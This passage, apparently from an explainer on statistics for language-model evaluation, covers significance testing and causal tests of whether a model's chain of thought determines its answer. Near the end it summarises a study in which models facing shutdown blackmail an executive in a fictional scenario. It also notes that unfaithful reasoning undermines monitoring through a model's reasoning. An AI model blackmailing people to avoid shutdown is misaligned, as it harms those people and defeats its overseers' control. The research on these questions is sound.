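With 50 problems, the statistically significant estimates are about the same size whether the true effect is 0.05 or 0.12, so they do little to distinguish the two. When the true effect is 0.05, about 3% of the significant estimates have the wrong sign.

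This matters most for readers of published work. If 100 teams each tested an instruction with a true effect of 0.05 on 50 problems, about 11 would get a significant result. If only those 11 published, the published results would make the effect look three times too large, even if every team did its analysis perfectly. The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance, so it disappears if all 100 teams publish.

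### Testing many treatments

The same selection happens inside one study when a team tries many treatments and reports the best. Suppose the team tests 20 instructions that have no effect. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. The best of the 20 estimates would be about +0.13 on average, slightly more than the team's actual +0.12. So the team's result would be unremarkable if "check your answer before finishing" were the best of 20 instructions it tried. Okita's comparison of the top concept with a single unrelated one had this problem.

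The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 20 instructions, each instruction needs a p-value below 0.0025. In the exact McNemar test, that takes at least ten discordant pairs, even when they all go in the same direction. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

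The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, which would have had a p-value of about 0.03 if tested alone. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only total scores were available, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.

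Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed. A team with 50 problems is usually better off choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the others as ideas for a later study.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team can also get a false positive by checking its results too often. Suppose it labels ten problems at a time, tests after each batch, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05 or it reaches 50 problems. An instruction that has no effect then has five chances to appear significant. Under the normal approximation, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and it would keep growing if the team added more batches.

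The team can look at the results early if the plan allows for it. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets very strict thresholds for the early looks and relaxes them later. With five equally spaced looks, the team could stop halfway only for an overwhelming result, but would need only p < 0.041 at the end. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models act on without mentioning, combined this method with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction. It detected 52 biases, with effects from 1.5 to 6.0 points.

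Only 35 of the 52 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, even though the corrected tests were stricter than a 95% interval. A likely reason is that the intervals use the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate samples and ignores the pairing. A paired interval such as Bonett–Price would have matched the test better.

Some evaluations, such as public leaderboards that keep adding models, have no planned end. Kotawala describes tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. On a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, these tests needed about 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same gap because their threshold is stricter.

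### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The team's p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the instruction is useless. The interval includes zero, but it also includes +0.25, which would be a very large benefit from adding five words. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to make models fairer graders, could detect improvements of about 4 to 5 points with 400 paired items. It asks readers to interpret a non-significant difference as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect". It also ran seven tests without correcting for their number. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 30%.

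To argue that an effect is negligible, a team should state the range of effects it considers negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. Suppose the team would ignore any effect under 3 points, and the conditions disagree on 24% of problems. Even if its estimate were exactly zero, the team would need about 1,000 problems to get an interval from −0.03 to +0.03.

A related mistake is to compare two instructions by whether each has a significant effect. If one instruction gives 10 gains and 2 losses (p = 0.039) and another gives 9 and 3 (p = 0.146), only the first is significant, but the estimated effects are 0.16 and 0.12. The data give almost no reason to prefer the first. To find out which is better, the team has to compare the two directly on the same problems.

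### How many papers report any of this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers with a shared list of questions. Only 16.0% of the papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results.

In Bean and colleagues' results, this figure includes papers that gave only an error bar, so the share that ran a statistical test may be lower. Later papers often quote the figure as the share that ran a test, and Bean and colleagues also describe it that way in their recommendations. When two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but it would have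 to be far off to change the conclusion that most of these papers compared models without any measure of chance.

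## Does a model's chain of thought cause its answer?

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, it may use that reasoning to reach the answer, or it may reach the answer some other way. Bao and colleagues call the first case "reasoning" and the second "explaining". Readers usually assume the first, and the difference matters to anyone who uses the written reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer. Whether the written reasoning causes the answer is a question about treatment effects, because a researcher can replace the reasoning, let the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes.

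Bao and colleagues did this with several models on six sets of problems. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to reasoning models, which write a long draft before presenting a solution.

### The variables and the treatments

The two studies divide a model's work into parts:

- The *instruction* (Z) is the task description and the wording around the problem. The problem itself never changes.
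- The *thinking* (T) is the long draft. Only reasoning models have it.
- The *chain of thought* (X) is the step-by-step solution.
- The *answer* (Y) is the final line, which is right or wrong.

One hypothesis is that the chain of thought (X) affects the answer (Y) when the instruction (Z) stays fixed. Its null hypothesis is that E[Y | Z, do(X)] − E[Y | Z] = 0. A second hypothesis is that the instruction affects the answer when the chain of thought stays fixed. For reasoning models, Fu and colleagues also test whether the thinking affects the answer when the instruction and the chain of thought stay fixed.

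Bao and colleagues used two treatments for the chain of thought. One replaced the model's reasoning with a correct solution, which they had for four of the six sets of problems. The other corrupted the model's own reasoning by swapping numbers at random in maths problems and negating the last third of the statements in logic problems. The reported effects of corruption come from a method they chose partly because it worked. In earlier attempts, negating statements near the beginning or middle made little difference, and shuffling the steps usually made the model start again from scratch.

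They also applied two treatments to the instruction. In one, GPT-4 reworded it, for example to ask the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective would. In the other, they added a misleading hint, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

### From significance tests to a diagram

Bao and colleagues tested each effect with McNemar's test and a threshold of 0.01. If any treatment of a variable had a significant effect, they drew an arrow from that variable to the answer. The two possible arrows give four diagrams:

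| Type | Arrow from chain of thought | Arrow from instruction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons (the ideal) |
| II. Common cause | No | Yes | The model explains an answer it reached another way |
| III. Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| IV. Isolation | No | No | The answer depends on the problem alone, perhaps from memory |

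These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, with asterisks for significant effects:

| Problems | Number | Control accuracy | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Reworded instruction | Misleading hint | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 500 | 0.782 | −0.014 | −0.018 | −0.250* | −0.554* | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 500 | 0.454 | +0.184* | −0.454* | +0.034 | −0.042 | Full connection |
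| GSM8K (school maths) | 500 | 0.742 | +0.258* | −0.724* | 0.000 | +0.004 | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 600 | 0.520 | +0.257* | −0.093* | −0.003 | −0.017* | Full connection |
| FOLIO (logic) | 204 | 0.588 | – | −0.093* | −0.010 | −0.025 | Causal chain |
| LogiQA (logic) | 600 | 0.480 | – | −0.040* | −0.007 | −0.047* | Full connection |

The large effects are informative whether or not one accepts the diagrams. On addition, GPT-3.5's answers mostly didn't depend on its reasoning, but a wrong hint often changed them. The reasoning was unnecessary for most sums, since the model got 96.2% of them right when it answered directly. On multiplication, the written steps clearly influenced the answers, since the model got 54.2% of the problems right with no reasoning but none right after corrupted reasoning.

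Multiplication has an arrow from the instruction only because Bao and colleagues repeated the instruction tests with correct reasoning inserted. In those repeated tests, the misleading hint lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. FOLIO and LogiQA had no correct reasoning to insert, so each had three tests instead of six, which left fewer chances to find an arrow.

If the diagrams describe how a model works, it should rarely reach a right answer after wrong reasoning, or a wrong answer after right reasoning, on tasks where its diagram is a causal chain. Bao and colleagues checked for these mismatches, partly by hand. GPT-3.5 roughly fits the pattern, with mismatches on 64.8% of the addition problems and at most 12.5% on GSM8K and FOLIO. GPT-4 fits it less well, with mismatches on 17.8% of multiplication problems, where its diagram is a causal chain, but only 6.0% on ProofWriter, where its diagram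 is a full connection.

A mismatch also doesn't rule out useful reasoning by the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems similar to those in training, without ever writing a valid chain of thought. The paper warns that they may have reasoned internally in ways the text didn't show.

### The diagram depends on the sample size

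The misleading hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO and 1.7 points on ProofWriter, but only the ProofWriter drop was significant. FOLIO has 204 problems, so a 2.5-point drop is a net loss of five correct answers. Even if those five were the only answers that changed, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.063. For p to fall below 0.01, the net loss must be at least eight answers, which is 3.9 points on FOLIO but only 1.3 points on ProofWriter.

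Corrupting GPT-4's chain of thought lowered its accuracy on FOLIO by 4.9 points. The drop wasn't statistically significant, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the chain of thought to the answer. GPT-3.5's diagram for LogiQA has that arrow, even though the effect was smaller, at 4.0 points.

Suppose the team with the 50 maths problems runs these tests on its own model. Corrupted reasoning turns 6 right answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right, and a misleading hint does the same to 2 and 1. The effects are −0.10 and −0.02. Now suppose larger samples give exactly the same proportions:

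| Problems | Corrupted reasoning | Misleading hint | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 losses, 1 gain (p = 0.13) | 2 losses, 1 gain (p = 1) | Isolation |
| 500 | 60 losses, 10 gains (p < 0.001) | 20 losses, 10 gains (p = 0.10) | Causal chain |
| 5,000 | 600 losses, 100 gains (p < 0.001) | 200 losses, 100 gains (p < 0.001) | Full connection |

The team would conclude that its model recites answers from memory, reasons ideally, or does some of both, depending only on how many problems the team used.

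Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the types are not strictly defined, and that every model they tested mixes reasoning and explaining to some degree. Fu and colleagues add that all language models are fully connected to some extent, because each new word can depend on all the text before it. If that is right, a large enough study would find a full connection almost everywhere, and the size of each effect, with its confidence interval, would be more useful than the diagram.

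### Other reasons for a missing arrow

An average effect of zero would not prove that an arrow is missing from the causal graph, because gains and losses can cancel out. Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, solved just 1 of the 500 multiplication problems in the control condition, so no harmful treatment could have produced a significant drop in accuracy. Its "isolation" on that task is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

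Corrupting a model's reasoning can also have a small effect because the model reads the reasoning, notices the error and fixes it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models, especially larger ones, often reached the right answer after corrupted reasoning even with the question removed. Without the question, they couldn't have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again.

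The causal chain requires the answer to depend on the question only through the written reasoning, but none of the treatments changes the question while keeping the reasoning fixed. A model could therefore ignore the hint and the chef, use both the question and the reasoning to answer, and still be assigned the ideal diagram.

### How the second study changed the rules

Fu and colleagues kept only the harmful treatments (the corrupted reasoning and the misleading hint) and dropped the correct reasoning and the reworded instruction. This makes the tasks more comparable, but it also changes the diagrams.

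GPT-4 on GSM8K is the clearest case. In the first study, correct reasoning significantly raised its accuracy from 0.948 to 1.000, while corrupted reasoning lowered it to 0.932, a change that was not significant. The first effect was enough to draw an arrow from the reasoning to the answer, making the diagram a causal chain. Fu and colleagues report the same 0.932 but leave out the correct-reasoning treatment, so their diagram has no such arrow and is classed as isolation, which they interpret as memorised answers. Yet GPT-4 solved all 26 of the problems it had got wrong when it was given correct reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with its reasoning having no effect on its answers.

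Of the 24 combinations of model and task that appear in both studies, seven have a different diagram in the second. The diagram for Llama 2 70B on multiplication changed from full connection to isolation. Correct reasoning had raised the model's accuracy from 0.016 to 0.196, but the second study doesn't count this increase.

Fu and colleagues also set every positive effect to zero, because they reasoned that a harmful treatment should only lower accuracy. This can erase real effects. When GPT-3.5 saw eight worked examples before each multiplication problem, the misleading hint significantly raised its accuracy, by 7.6 points. The hint was the correct answer with one digit changed, so it may have helped by revealing most of the answer. The first study counted this as an arrow from the instruction, while the second recorded an effect of zero and a causal chain.

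This affects one of the study's comparisons. With zero, two, four and eight worked examples, Fu and colleagues find 2, 3, 2 and 3 causal chains out of six tasks. Multiplication is one of them whenever there are examples, but in each of those cases the hint had significantly raised accuracy. The first study's rules would exclude these cases, leaving counts of 2, 2, 1 and 2, so adding examples never raises the number of causal chains above the two found without them.

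### The relative effect

A fall from 0.9 to 0 and a fall from 0.7 to 0 are different average effects, although both treatments did as much damage as they could. Fu and colleagues therefore divide each effect by the largest one possible. For a harmful treatment, this gives

relative ATE = (control accuracy − treated accuracy) / control accuracy

Both falls then count as 100%. Fu and colleagues warn against using the measure to compare different kinds of intervention. That should also rule out comparing maths with logic, because swapping numbers and negating statements are different kinds of intervention.

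The relative ATE is very unstable when control accuracy is low. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 1 of the 500 addition problems in the control condition and none with the misleading hint. That single problem produces a relative effect of 100%, which counts as much as any other task's effect in the model's average.

Fu and colleagues report that the average relative effect of the hint was 36.9% for this model and 19.7% for a version further trained on human preferences. They conclude that the preference training made the model less dependent on irrelevant parts of the instruction. But almost all of the improvement comes from addition. Without it, the averages are 24.3% and 23.7%.

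### Ordinary models and reasoning models

With these rules, Fu and colleagues find a causal chain in 9 of 30 cases (30%) for ordinary models and 19 of 30 (63%) for reasoning models. Each group has five models, each tested on six tasks.

For example, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solved 99.0% of the multiplication problems in the control condition, 98.8% with corrupted thinking, 65.2% with a corrupted chain of thought and 98.2% with a misleading hint. Only the corrupted chain of thought had a significant effect, a relative ATE of 34.1%, so the diagram is a causal chain.

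The test for thinking measures only the direct effect of the thinking on the answer, because it changes the thinking but keeps the chain of thought that followed it. If the thinking affected the answer only through the chain of thought, this direct effect would be zero however important the thinking was. In De Lara's example, adjusting for work experience hides part of the effect of a candidate's gender for the same reason.

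The gap between 30% and 63% also depends on which models are in each group:

| Models | Causal chains |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models | 6 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (newer, ordinary) | 3 of 6 |
| Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 9 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 10 of 12 |

The one fairly recent ordinary model does as well as the three reasoning models that learned by imitation. The tasks also differed, since the four older models had GSM8K where the others had the harder MATH500. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a thinking stage alone makes the answer depend more on the chain of thought, and Fu and colleagues agree that having one matters little.

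### Does reinforcement learning strengthen the link?

Fu and colleagues credit the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. QwQ-32B relies almost entirely on this method, and DeepSeek-R1 combines it with others. QwQ-32B has a causal chain on five of the six tasks, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, has one on three, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence by itself.

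They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR on maths problems and tested it before and after. The number of causal chains rose from one to four, but the average relative effect of corrupted reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The new causal chains appeared because the misleading hint stopped having a significant effect on three tasks. On LogiQA, the hint's relative effect fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, a small change that happened to cross the significance threshold. On addition, which isn't one of the four, it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

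So RLVR seems to have made the model less sensitive to hints on some tasks, without making it depend more on its reasoning. In a separate test that supports the first conclusion, Fu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to MATH500 problems, such as the values of two variables that the question never uses. These facts lowered the model's accuracy by 39% in relative terms before RLVR and by about 17% afterwards.

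Two other studies found that models trained with RLVR follow their written reasoning less. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) changed the conclusion at the end of a model's thinking and checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer matched 40.8% of the time for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 29.9% of the time after that model was trained further with RLVR. On a set of factual questions, the rate fell from 81.8% to 49.6%. QwQ-32B, one of the two best models in Fu and colleagues' study, had the lowest rates of the six models tested, at 19.5% on GPQA and 13.4% on the factual questions.

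In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the thinking of 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems. They counted a result as faithful if the insertion changed the position the model took in its later reasoning or its answer, and the model either stayed consistent throughout or openly explained any change of position. They found that 49.7% of results were unfaithful. Adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful results from 60.1% to 46.3% for one model family and from 61.4% to 50.9% for another.

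These results may conflict less than they seem to. RLVR may make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer when it reads misleading text, whether that text is a hint from the user or a flawed step in its own reasoning. Fu and colleagues count resistance to the hint as better reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues count resistance to a planted conclusion as unfaithfulness. Han and colleagues also count a model as unfaithful if it drops the planted reasoning without comment. By their definition, it is unfaithful even if it explains the error and returns to its original position, because the insertion changed nothing.

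Resistance to planted errors is useful when a model is solving problems, but less desirable when someone wants to monitor or control the model through its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues therefore care more about consistency than about correct answers.

### What does corrupted reasoning change?

The largest effect in the GPT-3.5 results, −0.724 on GSM8K, may not mean that the model followed the steps. The last step of a solved word problem usually contains the answer. Randomizing the numbers in the chain of thought would replace that answer too, so a model that simply copies the last number would answer incorrectly.

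In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested whether a model's chain of thought causes its answer, using GSM8K solutions that end with a sentence stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer sentence and kept the rest of the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

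Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer sentence separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

| | Correct answer sentence | Wrong answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Correcting the answer sentence raises accuracy by 0.77 on average over the two rows, and correcting the reasoning raises it by 0.22 on average over the two columns. Garcia emphasises how little the reasoning matters when the answer sentence is right (0.05), but correct reasoning adds 0.38 when the sentence is wrong. So the model uses the reasoning steps, mainly when they contradict the stated answer.

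Garcia's finding could explain part of the contrast between GSM8K and addition in Bao and colleagues' results. Their addition template lists the sum of each column and gives the total only in the answer line, so the model can't copy a final number from the reasoning. Garcia's finding can't explain the multiplication result. As in addition, the model has to work out the final number itself, here by adding up partial products, but corrupted reasoning still reduced accuracy to zero. For GPT-3.5, multiplication is therefore better evidence than GSM8K that the steps themselves matter.

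Copying also seems to be less common in larger models. When correct reasoning ended with a sentence stating a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. But Garcia ran this test on only 100 problems for each of the two larger models, and used no model with more than 33 billion parameters.

### Results on newer models

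The text in the thinking can still change the answers of newer and larger models a great deal. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence at the start of the thinking in which the model resolves to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, and gives a reason. Each model answered 50 such questions 100 times in each condition:

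| Model | No insertion | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Each figure is the share of lists that included the obvious choice. The control was an untouched run, so the comparison includes any effect of inserting text, but a neutral sentence probably would not remove Einstein from most lists. A bigger limitation is that the inserted sentence states a decision rather than a step in an argument. Hao and colleagues show that these models usually carry out a decision inserted into their thinking. Such a decision is closer to Garcia's answer sentence than to a chain of steps leading to a conclusion.

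Outside researchers can't easily run the same tests on the leading commercial models because, as Han and colleagues explain, the companies that host them often prevent users from editing the reasoning. Putting the altered reasoning into the conversation is a poor substitute, because the models often treat it as something the user wrote. The intervention is then closer to a misleading hint than to a change in the model's own chain of thought.

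## How much does one reasoning step matter?

Corrupting a whole chain of thought can show that a model uses its written reasoning, but not which parts it uses. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun, Shi and Song treat each step as a separate intervention. Their True-Thinking Score measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when they alter one step.

### The True-Thinking Score

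A step is usually one sentence. Zhao and colleagues first let the model finish and record its answer. They then cut the chain of thought off just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer. This is called an *early exit*. Next they alter the step and measure the probability again. They add a small random offset, from −3 to 3 but never 0, to the numbers in the step, or delete the step if it has no numbers.

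One such comparison isn't enough, because a step can matter in two ways. The answer may depend on that step, so that altering it changes the answer. Or the step may add redundant support, as a check or a second solution does, in which case altering it may change nothing because the earlier steps still support the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own test, which removes steps, has this weakness. A model that really reasons through several redundant routes would look as if its answer didn't depend on its reasoning.

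Zhao and colleagues therefore make the comparison twice. The *necessity effect* is the change in confidence when the earlier steps are intact. The *sufficiency effect* is the change when the numbers in all the earlier steps are altered too. The score is the average of their absolute values:

score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

Suppose one of the team's 50 problems asks for 17 × 24 + 12. The model answers 420, and one of its steps checks this by a different route. These are invented probabilities of the answer 420:

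| | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 (necessity) |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 (sufficiency) |

The score is (0.04 + 0.66)/2 = 0.35. The model clearly uses the check when the earlier steps are wrong, although the necessity effect alone would suggest that the check hardly matters. If the model ignored the check, the top row might be 0.98 and 0.97 and the bottom row 0.05 and 0.04, for a score of 0.01.

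A step that is purely a link can have a necessity effect of 1 but a sufficiency effect near 0, so its score, the average of the two, can't go much above 0.5. The same limit applies to a pure duplicate. Only a step that is both necessary and sufficient can reach 0.7. A sentence that states the answer could easily do so, since Garcia found that small models often copy a stated answer even when the reasoning before it supports a different one.

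### Most steps score close to zero

The 2026 version of the paper covers eleven open models with 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters. Most of the problems come from the MATH dataset and two American school competitions, AMC and AIME. Zhao and colleagues also used commonsense questions. The reasoning steps for these had few numbers to change, so they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps instead.

In Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, about 35% of steps scored 0.005 or less. The scores also have a long tail. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the mean score on AIME was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The 6.4% account for nearly all of the mean, since they would contribute 0.028 even if the steps above 0.7 scored only 0.7 and the rest scored only 0.3. The 2.3% is a poor estimate of how many steps matter, because the 0.7 threshold excludes steps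 that are only necessary or only sufficient.

Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication by an AI company, scored three models on 50 problems from MATH-500:

| Model | Steps per problem | Score 0.005 or less | Score 0.3 or more | Score 0.7 or more | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.7 | 59.3% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.1 | 55.1% | 11.1% | 3.0% | 60% |
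| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 5.0% | 70% |

The long tail appears again, but the first column of scores is probably too high. Thinking Machines measured confidence in the correct answer, while the original method uses the model's own answer. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one may stay near zero even when a step is altered, so every step scores near zero, however much the model used it. This could explain the low scores for steps in wrong solutions, which Thinking Machines attributes to the model never finding a workable approach.

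The results also depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Thinking Machines split the text at words such as "Wait" and found that 36% to 57% of self-checking steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with 12% to 21% in the original study. With this split, "Wait, let me re-check" could be a step by itself, and such an announcement can have no effect even if the check that follows has one.

Zhao and colleagues also removed low-scoring steps and trained a model on its own shortened solutions. Its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, without a loss of performance. (The paper's text gives the cut as 66%, which is about the share that remained.) The model can therefore do without these steps, but it may still have been using them, because a solution can contain two routes to the answer when either would be enough.

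Experiments on the model's internals give some support for including the sufficiency effect in the score. Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's internal values that separates high-scoring steps from steps with a score of zero, then shifted the values along or against it to make the model follow or ignore a step. In two tests on MATH, directions found with the full score changed the answer in 38.0% and 62.5% of cases, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for directions found with the necessity effect alone.

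### What the average is taken over

Zhao and colleagues call the necessity and sufficiency effects average treatment effects. For one step in one solution to one problem, each effect averages over the words the model might produce next, not over problems. The probability of the answer already summarises those possible words. Each effect is similar to the problem-level effect τ(i), but narrower, because the solution so far is fixed as well as the problem. If the model solved the same problem again, it would write different steps.

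Averaging the scores over all the steps in the team's 50 problems still wouldn't give an ATE, because the scores ignore the sign of each effect. Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence by 0.2 for half of the steps and raises it by 0.2 for the other half. The average effect is zero, but the average absolute effect is 0.2. Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign on purpose, because a model can rely on a mistaken step as much as on a correct one.

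An average over steps also gives a problem with 60 steps twice the weight of a problem with 30. If the 50 problems have 30 steps each, the team has 50 clusters of related scores, not 1,500 independent ones.

### Absolute effects are biased upwards

Suppose the team can't read the model's probabilities. It instead samples ten answers with the original step and ten with the altered one, and counts how often each set gives the original answer. The step has no effect, and the model gives that answer half the time in both conditions. Estimates of +0.2 and −0.2 are then equally likely and cancel out on average. Taking absolute values turns both into 0.2, so they no longer cancel:

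| Answers sampled per condition | Average absolute estimate when the true effect is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

When the true effect is zero and the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute estimate is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error, rather than zero. Sampling more answers per step reduces this bias, but scoring more steps doesn't, because the bias pushes every score in the same direction. The bias also becomes negligible when the true effect is several times the standard error, because the estimate then almost never has the wrong sign.

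In this example, the team would need about 13,000 answers per condition to bring the average absolute estimate down to 0.005. With fewer answers, many steps that do nothing would appear to have an effect.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require sampling answers. If the altered step makes no difference to the model, the two readings should be the same. For an answer of several tokens, Thinking Machines multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens.

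The score still contains some noise, because another set of random offsets could change it and the software may not give identical results twice. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), a study of the effects of single tokens, sent two identical batches of requests seconds apart with the same random seeds, and the batches disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates. The paper recommends running a duplicate batch to measure this noise. A duplicate is especially useful for absolute effects, because errors that cancel out in an average of signed effects inflate an average of absolute effects. The team could measure the noise by comparing each step with an unchanged copy of itself and seeing how far the score is from zero.

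### Resampling a step and everything after it

An early exit shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that point, but normally it would keep reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let it continue. They remove a sentence and everything after it, then have the model continue from there 100 times. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence, excluding continuations whose new sentence means nearly the same as the original.

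The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence comes to about 290,000 continuations.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. With early exits, though, calculations had the largest effects. The methods can differ, for example, on the problem of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards the wrong answer, 20, but in its thirteenth sentence suggests converting the number to decimal first. Continuations that keep this suggestion reach the right answer, 19, much more often. An early exit just after the suggestion misses its effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

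Bogdan and colleagues measure the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical and positive otherwise. Estimates of it are therefore biased upward, like estimates of an absolute effect. They warn that the estimates become unreliable when few replacements, say fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's effect as the probability of reaching the original answer after the step minus the probability just before it, so the effect can be positive or negative. In one geometry solution, a step expressing doubt about a point's coordinates raised this probability from about 52% to 94%. A similar-sounding doubt earlier in the solution had no effect.

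Du and colleagues sample 50 continuations at each point, so chance alone can produce sizeable effects. If the true probability is 0.5 both before and after a step, the two estimates will differ by more than 0.1 about 27% of the time. Testing hundreds of steps separately would therefore produce many false positives. They instead look for places where the probability jumps and stays at its new level, which lets them combine data from neighbouring steps. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 0.1.

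Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in a test on maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Consequential steps were less common on easier problem sets. If the model is almost certain from the start to reach its answer, no single step can make that answer much more likely.

### When a removed idea comes back

After researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Ordinary resampling then measures the effect of removing the sentence, not the idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) count how many times they must remove an idea before the model stops repeating it, and estimate the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never reappears.

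They tested this on four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. They took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Ordinary resampling gave fairly similar results for all types of sentence. With the stricter measure, planning sentences had noticeably larger effects, while statements about self-preservation had almost none.

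The stricter measure also has a problem, because whether an idea returns is part of the run's outcome. A run where the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The comparison itself therefore produces some of the large effect measured for planning. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, since runs that never mentioned it still ended much the same way.

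### Where the methods disagree

The True-Thinking Score measures whether the answer the model would give now depends on the text of a step. Resampling measures whether writing that step changed where the solution was likely to end up. A step can matter a lot in one sense and very little in the other:

| Kind of step | True-Thinking Score | Effect by resampling |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation the model would make in almost every run | High if the model uses the result | Near zero |
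| A plan that the model has not yet carried out | Near zero | Possibly large |
| A result the model later checks and would correct | Possibly high | Small |

Du and colleagues give an example of the first kind. A model has to work out the parts of a logical expression to evaluate it, and a capable model will do so every time researchers resample it. So writing down a part doesn't make the answer any more likely, even though the part is necessary.

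The third kind is common in long solutions. In the binary-digits problem, the model converts 66666 from base 16 to 419,430 in decimal and gets 19 binary digits. This conflicts with its first answer, so it redoes the whole conversion. If the first conversion had contained an error, the second might have corrected it. An early exit prevents such corrections.

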